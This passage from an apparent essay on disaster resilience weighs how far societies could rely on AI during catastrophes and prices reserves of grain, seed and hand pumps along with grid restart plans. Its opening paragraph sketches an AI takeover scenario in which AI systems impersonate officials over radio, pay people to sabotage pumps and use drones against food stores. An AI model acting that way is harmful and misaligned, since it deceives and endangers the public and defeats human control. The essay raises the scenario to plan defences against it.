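A more capable AI might attack the fallback too. It could imitate an official's voice over the radio and order a town to send its grain away, or pay people to damage pumps. Christiano expects many people would sympathize with the AI systems. If the systems controlled drones or other weapons, they could destroy the stores. A grain reserve also would not reverse AI control of military force, which Carl Shulman, another commenter on the 2019 post, stressed is part of the scenario's outcome.

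Simple precautions would help against the weaker attacks. Towns could confirm important radio orders with printed one-time codes or a courier, and spread supplies over several sites. People would also have to prepare the fallback before AI systems could interfere with it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both AI control and recovery after a catastrophe. If one AI system manages a country's emergency stores and also monitors other AI systems for misbehavior, losing it would weaken both the country's recovery and its control of AI.

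### A rule for planning with AI

At the start of a disaster, officials may not know which of the four cases they are in, but the same three-part rule works in all of them. AI may help prepare plans beforehand. People then check, print and test those plans. During the disaster, people must be able to carry out the plans without AI, although they may use it as long as it works and its output matches physical checks.

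This lets a country use AI in a volcanic winter without depending on it in a war. The rule also allows fixed automation, such as protective relays.

| Function | What AI could prepare | What people would keep on paper | How people would carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain reserves | Best sites, stock rotation, delivery routes | Ration tables, stock lists, road maps | Count stock and hand out fixed rations |
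| Seed distribution | Best varieties for each district and climate | One planting sheet per district | Deliver local seed and plant it with hand tools or animals |
| Grid restart | Safe switching orders, tested in simulations | A switching order for each local island | Trained crews and standalone relays |
| Water supply | Ways to supply essential areas with fewer pumps | Valve maps and opening orders | Hand valves, gravity tanks and hand pumps |

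**Grain reserves.** A person needs about 600 grams of grain a day to get roughly 2,100 calories, so a town of 50,000 needs about 30 tonnes a day. A 90-day reserve is 2,700 tonnes. At an assumed $300 a tonne, it would cost $810,000, or about $16 per person, before storage. If every country built such a reserve at once, it would take about 16% of a year's global grain harvest, and Moersdorf and colleagues warn that larger reserves could raise prices and worsen hunger now. Building the reserves over ten years would reduce that effect.

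AI could find the best places for the food stores, but the emergency ration should follow a rule that a clerk can apply. If the town has 2,700 tonnes of food for 50,000 people, each person can have 600 grams a day for 90 days or 450 grams a day for 120 days. A live AI planner could do better by adjusting for age, health and expected deliveries, so the town should use one if it can.

**Seed distribution.** Many farmers in industrial countries buy their seed from large companies, and most corn comes from hybrid seed that farmers cannot reliably save and replant. AI could identify other varieties that would suit local soils in several scenarios, such as normal sunlight without fertilizer or a much colder climate. Farmers could then test these varieties on small plots every year.

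Denkenberger and colleagues use a figure of four hectares of wheat for each farmer working without machinery, enough to feed about 20 people. The town would therefore need 2,500 farmers and 10,000 hectares. At 150 kilograms per hectare, it would need 1,500 tonnes of seed, which would cost $750,000 at an assumed $500 a tonne. The town could eat that much grain in 50 days, so it would need to store the seed separately and guard it. It could store less if its farmers already saved seed.

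**Grid restart.** AI could search thousands of switching sequences for ones that avoid overloads, and engineers could check the best in ordinary simulations. The printed plans should cover small islands as well as the whole grid, because no switching order can send power through a destroyed transformer, and large transformers can take 12 to 24 months to replace. ALLFED researchers have also studied generating electricity for critical services with cars adapted to run on gas from heated wood. The main cost is keeping trained crews, as in the earlier example of utilities that operate by hand.

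**Water supply.** At 15 liters per person a day, the town needs 750,000 liters a day. If each hand pump supplies 10,000 liters a day, 75 pumps would be enough. At an assumed $10,000 each, including the well, they would cost $750,000. ALLFED describes a study in which deep frost during a severe nuclear winter freezes up to nine million kilometers of city water pipes and threatens the water supply of more than two billion people. AI could identify the pipes at greatest risk beforehand, and people could protect many of them by piling soil on top.

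Together, the grain, seed and pumps would cost the town about $2.3 million, or $46 per person, plus storage, replacement and training. At the same cost per person, a country of 50 million people would spend $2.3 billion. These figures use assumed prices. A country with good wells or large farm stocks would need to buy much less.

The rule also has drawbacks that are harder to quantify. Printed plans go out of date when a bridge closes or a pump is replaced. A plan simple enough for tired people to follow will usually waste more food or fuel than one an AI adjusts every hour. And if many countries use the same model to write their plans, printing would only preserve its mistakes, so people who did not work with the model need to check its assumptions and run drills.

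EIS Council's *Building The Bridge Back from Armageddon* argues that nobody could sort out the chaos of a long blackout across much of a continent. This is a good argument against running everything by hand from one control room. If each town had its own reserve and ration rule, fewer decisions would need central coordination, but people would still have to arrange transfers between towns. They could use AI for this if it still worked, and otherwise follow a simpler schedule agreed in advance.

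Planning costs much less than buying supplies. *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) evaluates spending about $40 million on preparing for a loss of industry, which is less than 2% of the cost of the supplies in the example. Planners could use that money to find out which supplies a country lacks before it buys any. The paper estimates a 50% to 88% probability that the spending would do more good per dollar than research on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. An earlier version by Denkenberger and colleagues concluded, however, that this safety research was more important overall and deserved more total money. Several of the researchers work with ALLFED, and their models rely on very uncertain estimates of rare disasters.
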